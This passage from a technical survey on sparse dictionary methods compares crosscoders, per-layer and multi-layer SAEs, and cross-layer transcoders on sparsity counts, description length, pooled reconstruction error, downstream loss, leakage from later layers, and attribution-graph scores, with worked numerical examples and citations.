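Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. Li accepts a pair if the error is at most 0.25. Two latents with identical directions and equal sizes but $\rho=0.8$ have an error of 0.4, so they fail. For a crosscoder, the same formula applies to the decoder vectors joined over all layers, and $r$ is the ratio of the sizes of the full contributions.

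Once a latent has a match, the next step is to compare the two latents' norm profiles and masking results, then repeat the comparison under another sparsity rule. If a latent is wide under BatchTopK but splits into several narrow ones under L1-of-norms, BatchTopK may have caused the width, or the split may be latent decoupling. Latent scaling is needed to tell which.

| Norm profile | Input masking and regressions | Ablation in the language model | Likely interpretation |
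|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | One layer drives the latent, but others predict it equally well | Removing it early removes it later | A persistent feature that the encoder reads from one layer |
| Wide | Several layers drive it, and none predicts it well alone | Removing it at one layer leaves part of it at later ones | A feature that several layers build jointly |
| Wide | One layer drives it, and others predict it poorly | Little effect except near that layer | A local feature with misleadingly long decoder vectors |
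| Narrow | One layer drives it, and others predict it poorly | Effect only near that layer | A local feature, if latent scaling agrees |
| Changes with the seed or penalty | Any | Any | No reliable span for the individual latent |

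## Comparing reconstruction and sparsity on equal terms

A crosscoder and a set of per-layer SAEs can be equally sparse by one count and differ ninefold by another. For example, in a language model with 18 layers, a crosscoder might have 100 active latents on a typical token, each writing appreciably to nine layers, while 18 SAEs with 50 active latents each have 900 in total. Both average 50 active latents per layer if each crosscoder latent is counted once in every layer it writes to appreciably.

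| Count | Crosscoder | 18 SAEs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global L0 | 100 | 900 | Crosscoder nine times sparser |
| Latent-layer pairs | 900 | 900 | Equal |
| Latents writing to one layer, on average | 50 | 50 | Equal |
| L0 of a single dictionary | 100 | 50 | Crosscoder twice as dense |

The last row is never a fair comparison because it sets a total over 18 layers against a figure for one layer, though it is an easy comparison to make from two training logs. The choice among the other rows depends on the purpose. Global L0 suits a researcher who wants to explain what the whole model represents on a token, since they must look up each active latent. A researcher who studies only layer 7 has about 50 latents to consider with either dictionary, and gains nothing from the crosscoder latents' effects on other layers. For them, latent-layer pairs or the number of latents per layer is the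 better count. The average per layer can hide an uneven spread, such as 80 latents in the middle layers and 20 at either end, so it should be reported with the count for each layer.

### A cut-off for decoder norms

Strictly speaking, a crosscoder latent writes to every layer where its decoder norm isn't exactly zero. By that rule, the 100 latents would probably make 1,800 pairs. The figure of nine layers depends on a cut-off. Suppose, for simplicity, that every latent's norm peaks at layer 9 and shrinks by 30% with each layer away from the peak:

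| Smallest norm that counts, relative to the peak | Layers per latent | Latent-layer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 300 |
| 20% | 9 | 900 |
| 10% | 13 | 1,300 |
| 1% | 18 | 1,800 |

The same crosscoder is three times sparser than the SAEs at the first cut-off and twice as dense at the last. A count of pairs therefore means little without its cut-off, and reporting it at two or three cut-offs is better still. Norm coherence, the sum of a latent's norms divided by the largest, needs no cut-off and is about 5.4 here.

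Lawson and colleagues had a similar problem with a single SAE trained on all layers, where a latent's span is the set of layers at which it activates. They counted a layer if the latent was active there on more than 0.1% of tokens, and warn that the count depends strongly on this threshold. The count also conflicted with their main measure, the variance of the layers at which a latent activates, because in larger dictionaries the count was lower but the variance was higher.

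### Bits instead of latents

L0 also doesn't account for the number of latents in the dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation vector, so it would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent but reveal no structure.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring description length, the number of bits needed to send a token's latent activations to someone who already has the decoder. For $L_0$ active latents out of $D$, an approximate upper bound is

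$$\mathrm{DL}\lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

Identifying an active latent takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and giving its activation takes another $B$ bits. An SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and $B=7$ therefore needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, though the SAE loses 7% of the variance. At the opposite extreme, the paper describes a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and gives its description length as 13,993 bits. That figure multiplies the two bit counts, but the formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shorter description, but by a much smaller margin.

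In the 18-layer example, suppose the crosscoder has 294,912 latents and the 18 SAEs have 16,384 each, which gives the same total. The bound is then $100\times(7+18.2)\approx 2{,}517$ bits for the crosscoder and $900\times(7+14)=18{,}900$ bits for the SAEs. The ratio is 7.5 instead of nine, because picking one latent out of the larger dictionary takes about four more bits.

The receiver also needs the decoder, and the crosscoder's is 18 times as large. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave this out because the decoder is sent only once, so its share of the total becomes negligible with enough data. With 2,048-dimensional activations and 8 bits per weight, the crosscoder's extra weights take about 82 billion bits. The crosscoder saves about 16,400 bits per token, so it makes up the difference after about 5 million tokens.

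However, the bound is somewhat unfair to the SAEs. If a feature persists from layer 5 to layer 6, then when its latent at layer 5 is active, the duplicate at layer 6 is almost certain to be active too, so an efficient code would use few bits for the duplicate. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this idea for hierarchies of concepts, in which a latent for birds can be active only if one for animals is. If the same coding worked for duplicates across layers, it would remove much of the crosscoder's advantage in bits, but not its advantage in the number of latents a person has to read.

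Description length also helps to decide when a joint latent is worthwhile. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. Two latents, one for each, have an average L0 of 0.20. Adding a third for the tokens where both are present, and restricting the first two to the rest, always lowers L0. The number of bits needed to say which latents are active does not always fall:

| | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
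|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent, together on 1% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A and B together on 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

If A and B are the presence of one concept at two layers, description length favors a joint latent when A and B usually occur together. L0 favors it even when they rarely do. Ayonrinde and colleagues tested description length only on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal error, the one with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, while sparser and wider SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits.

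### Three meanings of size

"Same size" is just as ambiguous as "same sparsity". The table uses 18 layers with 1,000-dimensional activations and leaves out biases.

| Dictionary | Total latents | Latents that can write to a given layer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal crosscoder | 18,000 | 18,000 | 648 million |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | 18,000 | 1,000 at the first layer, 18,000 at the last | 189 million |
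| 18 SAEs with 1,000 latents each | 18,000 | 1,000 | 36 million |
| 18 SAEs with 18,000 latents each | 324,000 | 18,000 | 648 million |

The total number of latents determines how much work it takes to label them all. The number available to each layer matters more for reconstruction, because a larger set can include more specialized latents. The number of weights determines the memory needed and is a rough guide to training compute. A set of SAEs can match an acausal crosscoder on total latents or on weights, but not on both. Dead latents shouldn't count towards any of these measures.

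### Combining errors from several layers

A dictionary that covers 18 layers has 18 values of FVU, and there are two common ways to combine them. One is to take the plain average. The other is to pool the layers, dividing the total squared error by the total variance. Pooling is also an average, but it weights each layer by its share $w_\ell$ of the total variance:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\mathrm{FVU}_\ell,\qquad w_\ell=\frac{V_\ell}{\sum_k V_k}$$

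Here $V_\ell$ is the variance of the activations at layer $\ell$. Lawson and colleagues found that residual stream vectors grow longer with depth, so a pooled value in the original units may mostly reflect the late layers. The choice can change which dictionary looks better, as in this invented case:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 9 | 90 | | |
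| FVU, dictionary A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.267 | 0.121 |
| FVU, dictionary B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

If a paper gives the value for every layer, readers can see that A is better only at layer 3. They can also see trade-offs between layers, such as the worse reconstruction of the last nine layers under Cross-Layer TopK.

The same weighting can mislead within one layer. In the middle layers of the models that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studies, 70–99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, which SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. If that direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

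$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}\approx(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

In GPT-2, where the direction accounts for 97% of the variance, an overall FVU of 0.4% corresponds to an FVU of about 14% in all other directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.04% corresponds to 33%. The direction's share also changes with depth. In Pythia-1.4B it is much smaller at the last layer than in the middle, so the FVUs of these layers aren't directly comparable, and a low FVU in the middle doesn't mean that the dictionary works better there.

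This may explain an odd result for the standard crosscoder that Demou and colleagues trained on Pythia-410M. Its FVU was only 1.4%, but the average cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions was 0.87. If every token had a relative error of 1.4%, the similarity would be about 0.99. Most tokens therefore probably had a much larger relative error, while a few very large activations dominated the variance.

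Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes solves the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. It is safer to report FVU with and without the dominant direction at every layer.

### Curves, single points and training loss

Suppose one method has an FVU of 0.24 with 100 active latents and another has 0.22 with 150. At an L0 of 150, the first method would have the lower error if its FVU fell by 15%, to 0.204, but not if it fell by only 5%, to 0.228. Plotting FVU against L0 for each method shows which has the lower error at a given L0 and whether the curves cross. Dictionary size has to stay fixed along each curve, since a wider dictionary can lower error and L0 together. For multi-layer dictionaries, it helps to plot the curve twice, once against global L0 and once against latent-layer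 pairs.

Evaluation loss combines error and sparsity in one number, but it doesn't replace curves that plot one against the other. An L2-of-norms penalty biases the loss in favor of crosscoders, and under TopK the loss measures only error. Even if both sides use L1-of-norms with the same coefficient, the result holds only for that coefficient's weighting of error against activity.

### The 18-layer experiment of 2024

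Lindsey and colleagues trained one acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a language model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. The L1-of-norms penalty with a fixed coefficient kept the two losses comparable. For both approaches, they varied the total number of latents and the number of training steps, then chose the best number of latents for each compute budget. The main score was evaluation loss summed over layers.

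The note draws three conclusions:

- With equal total numbers of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs.
- With equal training compute, the SAEs did better. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.
- On squared error against global L0, with the SAEs' L0 summed over all 18 layers, the crosscoder had a very large advantage.

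These results are consistent because each comparison holds something different fixed. A crosscoder with $F$ latents takes as much compute per training step as 18 SAEs with $F$ latents each, which have $18F$ latents in total. When the total number of latents is equal, the crosscoder therefore has 18 times as many weights, uses 18 times as much compute per step, and has 18 times as many latents available to each layer. With those advantages, it would be surprising if the crosscoder did worse than the SAEs.

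If compute and training length are equal instead, the SAEs have 18 times as many latents in total as the crosscoder, many of them duplicates. The crosscoder did worse by a factor of only about two, which suggests that sharing latents across layers made up for most of the disadvantage of having fewer.

The third result uses global L0 to measure sparsity, whereas the L1-of-norms loss roughly tracks the number of latent-layer pairs. In the worked example at the start of this section, both sides have 900 pairs, so having one-ninth as many active latents does little to lower the crosscoder's loss.

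The advantage on global L0 is also the hardest to interpret. The points on that plot are the dictionaries with the best training loss at each compute budget, so dictionary size, training length and sparsity may all change from one point to the next. A sweep over the penalty coefficient would change only sparsity. The comparison also counts duplicate SAE latents separately, even if a researcher could merge them afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that clustering SAE latents with similar activations might in theory achieve the same consolidation, but they expect randomness in SAE training to make this difficult. They give no results for this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the advantage requires joint training. The experiment also covers only one language model, and they ask readers to treat it as preliminary.

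Lindsey and colleagues also tried less compute-intensive designs. Weakly causal crosscoders were slightly more compute-efficient than acausal ones and slightly less so than SAEs, but they needed dictionaries three to four times larger to match acausal crosscoders, perhaps partly because they have far fewer weights for the same number of latents. Crosscoders whose latents cover only a window of layers performed about as well as smaller acausal crosscoders with the same compute, so limiting the layers did not improve compute efficiency.

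### One SAE for many layers

The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues also shares latents across layers, but it is an ordinary SAE that treats each layer's activation vector as a separate training example. Each latent has one decoder vector for all layers, but its activation can differ from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the layers' vectors into one, which is closer to a crosscoder. They gave this up because a single set of activations for all layers doesn't show how information moves between them, and because it made single-layer errors harder to evaluate.

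One study compared multi-layer SAEs with single-layer SAEs on three Pythia models, using the same dictionary width and 32 active latents per layer for both. On Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the multi-layer SAE has 65,536 latents, while a full set of single-layer SAEs would have about 1.57 million. Training the multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute as training the full set, because each token gives it 24 training examples, one per layer. The multi-layer SAE reconstructed each layer about as well as the SAE trained on that layer. The comparison leaves out the last layer, whose activations serve mainly to predict the next token and could distort the results.

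This is good evidence that layers can share a dictionary, since a 24th of the latents gave similar error at equal sparsity per layer. But sharing probably doesn't reduce global L0 by much. A latent is often active at only one layer on a given token, so the 24 layers may have close to $24\times32=768$ different active latents in total. Latents may be active at so few layers partly because feature directions drift across layers, and a single decoder vector can't match all of them.

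*Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) shares latents only among layers with similar activations. It groups layers by the angles between their activations and trains one SAE per group. Every SAE has 128 active latents per vector. On Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B, grouping saved 43–54% of the compute needed to train one full-size SAE per layer, and raised average FVU by about 0.015.

They also ran a more closely matched comparison, in which each layer has its own smaller SAE. These SAEs match the grouped ones in total number of latents, training compute, and number of active latents per layer. A third version groups the layers evenly, without regard to similarity.

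| Average FVU | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers grouped by similarity | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
| Layers grouped evenly | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.189 |
| Smaller SAE for every layer | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.188 |

At equal size, sparsity and compute, sharing latents reduced FVU by 3–6% when layers were grouped by similarity, but made almost no difference with even groups. The table covers only one sparsity level and doesn't report variation between training runs, so differences as small as 0.001 are not meaningful. The values may also not be comparable with those in other papers, because Ghilardi and colleagues define FVU with squared errors in the main text but without squaring in the appendix.

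The next table shows what each of these comparisons held equal. The entries describe the multi-layer dictionary relative to the single-layer ones.

| Comparison | Total latents | Active latents per layer | Training compute | Error or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, equal latents | Same | Free to vary | More | Much lower loss |
| Lindsey and colleagues, equal compute | Free to vary | Free to vary | Same | Higher loss |
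| Lawson and colleagues, Pythia-410M | 1/24 | Same | About the same | About the same |
| Ghilardi and colleagues, full-size SAEs | Fewer | Same | About half | FVU higher by 0.015 |
| Ghilardi and colleagues, smaller SAEs | Same | Same | Same | FVU 3–6% lower |

None of the last three rows involves a crosscoder. A multi-layer or grouped SAE computes a new set of activations for each layer, whereas a crosscoder describes all its layers with one set. The results support sharing decoder directions between similar layers, but they don't test whether one activation can describe several layers.

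### Equal L0 for unequal tasks

Two comparisons that include crosscoders match L0 but not how much the latents have to reconstruct. In the SAE baseline of Demou and colleagues, 64 active latents reconstruct one layer for the SAE and eight for the crosscoder. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares RouteSAE with a TopK SAE on layer 11 and a crosscoder on the middle half of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at similar L0. RouteSAE chooses one layer for each token and reconstructs only that layer's activations with a shared SAE.

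To count interpretable latents, Shi and colleagues kept only activations above 15 and required at least four different contexts for each latent. RouteSAE had over 4,000 such latents, the TopK SAE over 3,000 and the crosscoder about 200. But the size of a crosscoder's activations depends on its decoder norms and on a sum over layers, so a threshold of 15 may not be equally strict for all three. Shi and colleagues think the best threshold for the crosscoder is probably lower. The crosscoder latents that passed seem to have been about as clear as the TopK SAE's. GPT-4o rated samples of them about 3.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.7 to just over 4.0 for the TopK SAE and over 4.4 for RouteSAE.

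Shi and colleagues also had no official crosscoder code, and they say their version may not reflect what crosscoders can do. The low count is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders.

### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released on 19 December, could support a better comparison. For each of five Gemma 3 models, it includes weakly causal crosscoders on four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, and separate SAEs on the same layers. However, the technical paper by McDougall and colleagues doesn't compare the two. Its curves of error against L0 cover only single-layer SAEs, transcoders and CLTs.

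The paper's only crosscoder result concerns initialization from trained SAEs. The average cosine similarity between the decoder vectors and their starting values fell during training but stayed fairly high. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations of the latents a multi-layer dictionary needs. That is plausible, but the vectors might also have stayed close because training settled near its starting point. The similarity doesn't show that the result is a good crosscoder without the error of one trained from random weights for comparison.

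The curves for transcoders and CLTs show that a linear skip connection, which adds a learned linear function of the MLP's input to the predicted output, lowers FVU for both. But their L0 values also can't be compared directly, because a CLT's L0 is a total over all layers and a transcoder's covers only one. On the 18-layer Gemma 3 270M, a released CLT with a target L0 of 150 has about eight active latents per layer. Transcoders with target L0s of 10 and 100 have totals of 180 and 1,800 active latents across the model.

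Researchers could make the missing crosscoder comparison with the released weights. The sizes already match, since a crosscoder with 64,000 latents has the same number of latents as four SAEs with 16,000 each, and one with 256,000 matches four SAEs with 64,000 each. Sparsity is harder to match. Latents from the crosscoder's four layers can write to four, three, two and one layers respectively, which averages 2.5 if the active latents come equally from each layer.

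| | Target L0 | Global L0 | Latent-layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 50 or 150 | 50 or 150 | At most about 125 or 375 |
| Four SAEs | 10, 50 or 150 each | 40, 200 or 600 | 40, 200 or 600 |

None of the three SAE settings matches a crosscoder exactly, but together they give a curve of error against active latents. Reading that curve at 50 and 150 active latents would compare SAEs and crosscoders at equal global L0, and reading it at about 125 and 375 would compare them at equal numbers of latent-layer pairs. The crosscoders should have the advantage at equal global L0 if the four layers share many features. The comparison at equal latent-layer pairs would be more informative, because a crosscoder gains nothing there by merging duplicates. Neither comparison would equalize compute, since the crosscoders started from already-trained SAEs.

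## Comparing downstream loss and behaviour

Two dictionaries with the same FVU can affect a network's predictions quite differently. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained CLTs on CLIP, a network that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. On CIFAR-100 with the smaller image patches, their JumpReLU and TopK versions both explained 93.7% of the variance of the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. When the reconstructions replaced every MLP output, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 62.5% with JumpReLU and to 58.8% with TopK.

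This can happen because squared error weights all directions equally, while the network's output is far more sensitive to some than to others. For a small error $e$ in an activation vector, the change in the predictions is approximately $\tfrac12 e^\top F e$, where the matrix $F$ describes the output's sensitivity to each direction. Suppose the activations have a variance of 90 along one direction with sensitivity 0.001, and 10 along another with sensitivity 0.1. A dictionary with a squared error of 9 along the first direction has an FVU of 9% and changes the predictions by 0.0045, while one with a squared error of 3 along the second has an FVU of 3% but changes them by 0.15.

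In a case from Braun and colleagues, described in Shi and colleagues' survey of superposition, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output, and an SAE trained to preserve the output and later activations used two latents for the cluster. Error size is still a rough guide to the effect on loss, though. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the error of SAEs on a Gemma model into the part that a linear function of the activation can predict and the rest. Both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

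### Measures of changed predictions

Let $p$ be the model's distribution over the next token and $q$ the distribution after a reconstruction replaces some of its activations. For a text whose actual next token is $y$, the three usual measures are

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}=\mathbb E\big[\log p(y)-\log q(y)\big],\qquad \text{loss recovered}=\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{abl}}-\mathcal L_{q}}{\mathcal L_{\text{abl}}-\mathcal L_{p}},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

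$\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ is the increase in cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained to minimize. Loss recovered compares this increase with the increase caused by removing the activations, where $\mathcal L_{\text{abl}}$ is the loss after removal. KL divergence compares the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary and does not depend on which token actually came next.

Loss recovered depends heavily on what the researcher removes and how. Shi and colleagues point out that some studies set the activations to zero and others to their mean, so their scores aren't comparable. In this invented example, the original loss is 3.00:

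| Replaced activations | Loss after ablation | Loss with reconstruction | $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, zero ablation | 12.00 | 3.20 | 0.20 | 97.8% |
| Residual stream, mean ablation | 8.00 | 3.20 | 0.20 | 96.0% |
| One MLP's output, mean ablation | 3.10 | 3.02 | 0.02 | 80.0% |

The transcoder in the last row has the lowest score, yet it raises the loss only a tenth as much. Even $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ isn't comparable between an SAE and a transcoder at the same layer, because the SAE replaces the whole residual stream while the transcoder replaces only one component's contribution to it.

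If the text were sampled from the model, the average $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ would equal the average KL divergence. On human text, $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ can be smaller or negative. For example, if the model gives the actual next token a probability of 40% and the reconstruction raises this to 50%, $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ is −0.22, although the reconstruction has changed the model's predictions. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of fidelity to the model.

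*Crosscoding Through Time* reports typical values of $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ for its crosscoders, each of which covers two or three checkpoints at one middle layer. Averaged over three random seeds, the values range from 0.00 to 0.54 across three model families. The largest value comes from Pythia-1B after 286 billion training tokens. It means that the correct next token receives about 42% less probability, as a geometric average. The 0.00 comes from the same model after 128 million tokens. According to the paper, less trained checkpoints already have a high loss, so a poor reconstruction does less harm. A low $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ on a weak model therefore doesn't show that the dictionary is good.

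### Replacing one layer or all layers

The test of a single layer has four steps:

1. Run the model on held-out text and record the activations that the dictionary reads.
2. Encode them and compute the reconstruction for the chosen layer.
3. Run the model again with that reconstruction in place of the layer's activations at every token.
4. Compute the loss and the KL divergence, then repeat for the other layers.

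Replacing all layers at once is a harder test of the dictionary than replacing one. In the replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues, attention works as usual, but each encoder reads a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have altered. The CLT was not trained on such inputs, and its errors can compound from layer to layer. For example, if each of 17 replacements alone preserved the model's top prediction 96% of the time, and failures were independent, all 17 together would preserve it 50% of the time.

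This test doesn't work for an acausal crosscoder, which needs the activations of its last layer before it can reconstruct those of its first. Precomputing all the reconstructions from an unaltered run doesn't help either. Each one overwrites the whole residual stream, so only the last insertion would affect the output.

### Information from later layers

Even in the single-layer test, an acausal crosscoder has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its latents. It can use activations from layer 12 to reconstruct layer 3, while an SAE at layer 3 can use only layer 3 activations.

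Suppose that by layer 12, a network has computed that "bank" means a riverbank on certain tokens. Layer 3 already contains the riverbank feature at strength 1 on half of these tokens and lacks it on the other half. A latent driven by layer 12 is active on all of them. Its best decoder norm at layer 3 is 0.5, which lowers the average squared error from 0.5 to 0.25. But on the tokens where layer 3 lacks the feature, the reconstruction now includes information that the network had not yet computed. The later layers start with part of the answer, so the loss may make the latents look better than they are.

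Layer 12 contains no new information about the text, because the network computes it from layer 3 at the current and earlier tokens. The crosscoder instead supplies the result of nine layers of computation, which can also make up for details lost in the reconstruction of layer 3.

No one seems to have measured this leak directly. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) reports the KL divergence from replacing one layer's state at a time in eight language models. Averaged over models and layers, it was 0.062 for crosscoders and 0.083 for TopK SAEs. The crosscoders still read several layers, so the leak could account for some or all of this difference. The average over layers also can't show whether the crosscoders' advantage was greatest in early layers, as we would expect from the leak.

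The results in *Crosscoding Through Time* provide an indirect test, with later checkpoints in the role of later layers. Six checkpoints appear in two crosscoders each, once with a less trained companion and once with a more trained one:

| Model and training tokens | $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$, earlier companion | $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$, later companion | L0, earlier and later companion |
|---|---|---|---|
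| Pythia-1B, 1 billion | 0.07 | 0.05 | 88, 214 |
| Pythia-1B, 4 billion | 0.18 | 0.15 | 214, 190 |
| OLMo-1B, 4 billion | 0.20 | 0.14 | 184, 227 |
| OLMo-1B, 33 billion | 0.21 | 0.16 | 227, 182 |
| BLOOM-1B, 6 billion | 0.20 | 0.14 | 211, 112 |
| BLOOM-1B, 55 billion | 0.29 | 0.18 | 112, 96 |

The loss is lower with the later companion in all six cases, and in four of them the crosscoder also uses fewer active latents. A leak would produce these results, but they don't prove there is one. A later companion may also share more features with the checkpoint, which would leave more of the dictionary free for the remaining features.

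The cleanest remedy is to train a weakly causal crosscoder, which never uses later layers to rebuild earlier ones. With an existing acausal crosscoder, a researcher can instead replace the later layers' inputs with their means before encoding, and report the loss with and without this replacement. The difference is an upper estimate of the leak, because the crosscoder never trained on such inputs. The test suits the masked fmxcoders of Demou and colleagues somewhat better, because their training sometimes removes a layer's input.

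A simpler check is to compare losses at the last layer the crosscoder covers, where it has no later layers to read from. If the crosscoder's advantage over SAEs is large at early layers and disappears at the last one, the leak is a likely cause.

### Next-token agreement with transcoders

CLTs and PLTs avoid this problem, so it is fairer to compare them by replacing all MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all MLPs in their 18-layer model and measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With their largest CLT, which had 10 million latents, the two matched on about 50% of test tokens. This CLT's normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token.

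With the same total number of latents, CLTs agreed more often than PLTs did. The comparison also included the MLPs' own neurons, with all activations below a threshold set to zero. Both kinds of transcoder were substantially better than these thresholded neurons, at any threshold, on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated interpretability scores. CLTs and PLTs were matched only on the number of latents, and a CLT for this model has about five times as many weights as a PLT of the same size. With equal training compute, their results are closer.

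The 50% is an average over a deliberately difficult sample, which includes only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This leaves out easy cases such as the end of a common word. By contrast, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a transcoder replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on its own task prompts. Because the samples differ so much, we can learn little from these two figures about which transcoders are better.

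### Replacing MLPs in a vision model

The advantage of CLTs over PLTs did not carry over to CLIP. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained both with TopK and 128 active latents per layer, then replaced the MLPs of the version with larger image patches. The table shows classification accuracy when they replaced either the last five of the 12 MLPs or all of them, for every token:

| Dataset | Original | Last five, PLTs | Last five, CLT | All 12, PLTs | All 12, CLT |
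|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.10% | 62.08% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 42.96% | 43.10% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.02% | 80.44% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

The CLT did slightly better when it replaced only late layers, while the PLTs did better on all three datasets when they replaced all layers. Differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank the methods, but the 2.8-point gap on CIFAR-100 is more likely to reflect a real difference. The CLT was less accurate under full replacement even though it could combine more latents at each output, up to 1,536 active ones from 12 layers at the last output, compared with 128 for the PLT. One possible reason is that an error in a first-layer latent directly affects all 12 outputs in a CLT.

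Chatzoudis and colleagues also replaced the MLP outputs for only the summary token, which CLIP uses for classification. With all 12 layers replaced, accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original for both methods. This is a much weaker test because the image patches keep their original activations, and attention can still bring correct information from them to the summary token.

The KL figures, which are about 0.01 or less, come from replacing only the final MLP. On ImageNet-100, removing the source layer that contributed most to the CLT's reconstruction of this MLP raised KL from 0.007 to 0.232 and lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%. Keeping only the four largest contributions left accuracy at 80.6%. So most of what matters for classification comes from a few source layers, but the test doesn't show how well the CLT replaces the whole network.

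### Completeness and replacement

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for a single prompt. It keeps the original model's attention patterns and normalization factors, and adds error nodes that supply whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Its output therefore matches the original model's exactly, so agreement between the two can't be used to evaluate the transcoders. A more informative measure is how much of the output depends on the error nodes.

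The calculation starts from the attribution graph, whose nodes are input tokens, active latents, errors and possible outputs. Let $A$ contain the absolute edge weights, scaled so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on every other:

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The replacement and completeness scores, which Zhuo and colleagues also reported for their CLTs, both follow from $B$. Replacement counts only influence that passes entirely through latents, while completeness gives partial credit at each node. With $t$ the output, $T$ the set of input tokens, $w_v$ the influence of node $v$ and $\epsilon_v$ the share of its input that comes from errors,

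$$\text{replacement}=\sum_{s\in T}B_{t,s},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_v w_v\,(1-\epsilon_v)}{\sum_v w_v}$$

The best-known figures from this comparison are not averages:

| Measure | CLT | PLTs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 | One prompt, about patent examiners |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 | The same prompt |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | One prompt, an analogy between capitals |

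Ameisen and colleagues chose these graphs as illustrations. They also plotted average scores over 260 prompts, and switching from PLTs to CLTs improved these averages more than any other change they tried. There is therefore good evidence that CLTs score better than PLTs for this model, but the size of the gaps in the table may not be typical.

Path length can explain why the gap in replacement is large while the gap in completeness is small. Suppose every node on a path gets 80% of its input from latents or tokens. Completeness is then 0.80 for a path of any length, but replacement is $0.8^2=0.64$ for two steps and $0.8^4=0.41$ for four. Applying the same rule to the figures in the table gives $0.80^{2.3}=0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7}=0.40$ for the PLTs, close to the measured 0.61 and 0.37. The match is partly luck, since the path lengths come from another prompt. Still, it suggests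 that the CLT's higher replacement score comes mostly from shorter paths and only slightly from explaining more of the input at each step.

The scores also vary with the prompt and the method of calculation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rose with conversation length, and that the best-scoring dictionary had a slightly higher reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although these CLTs explain only 70–80% of the variance. These scores don't show that the CLTs are better than Anthropic's, because the models and prompts differ.

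Removing minor nodes from a graph also lowers the scores. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes its versions of the scores from the website Neuronpedia. These versions count only latents that a researcher has placed in named groups, so they measure something narrower.

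### Copenhagen and Denmark

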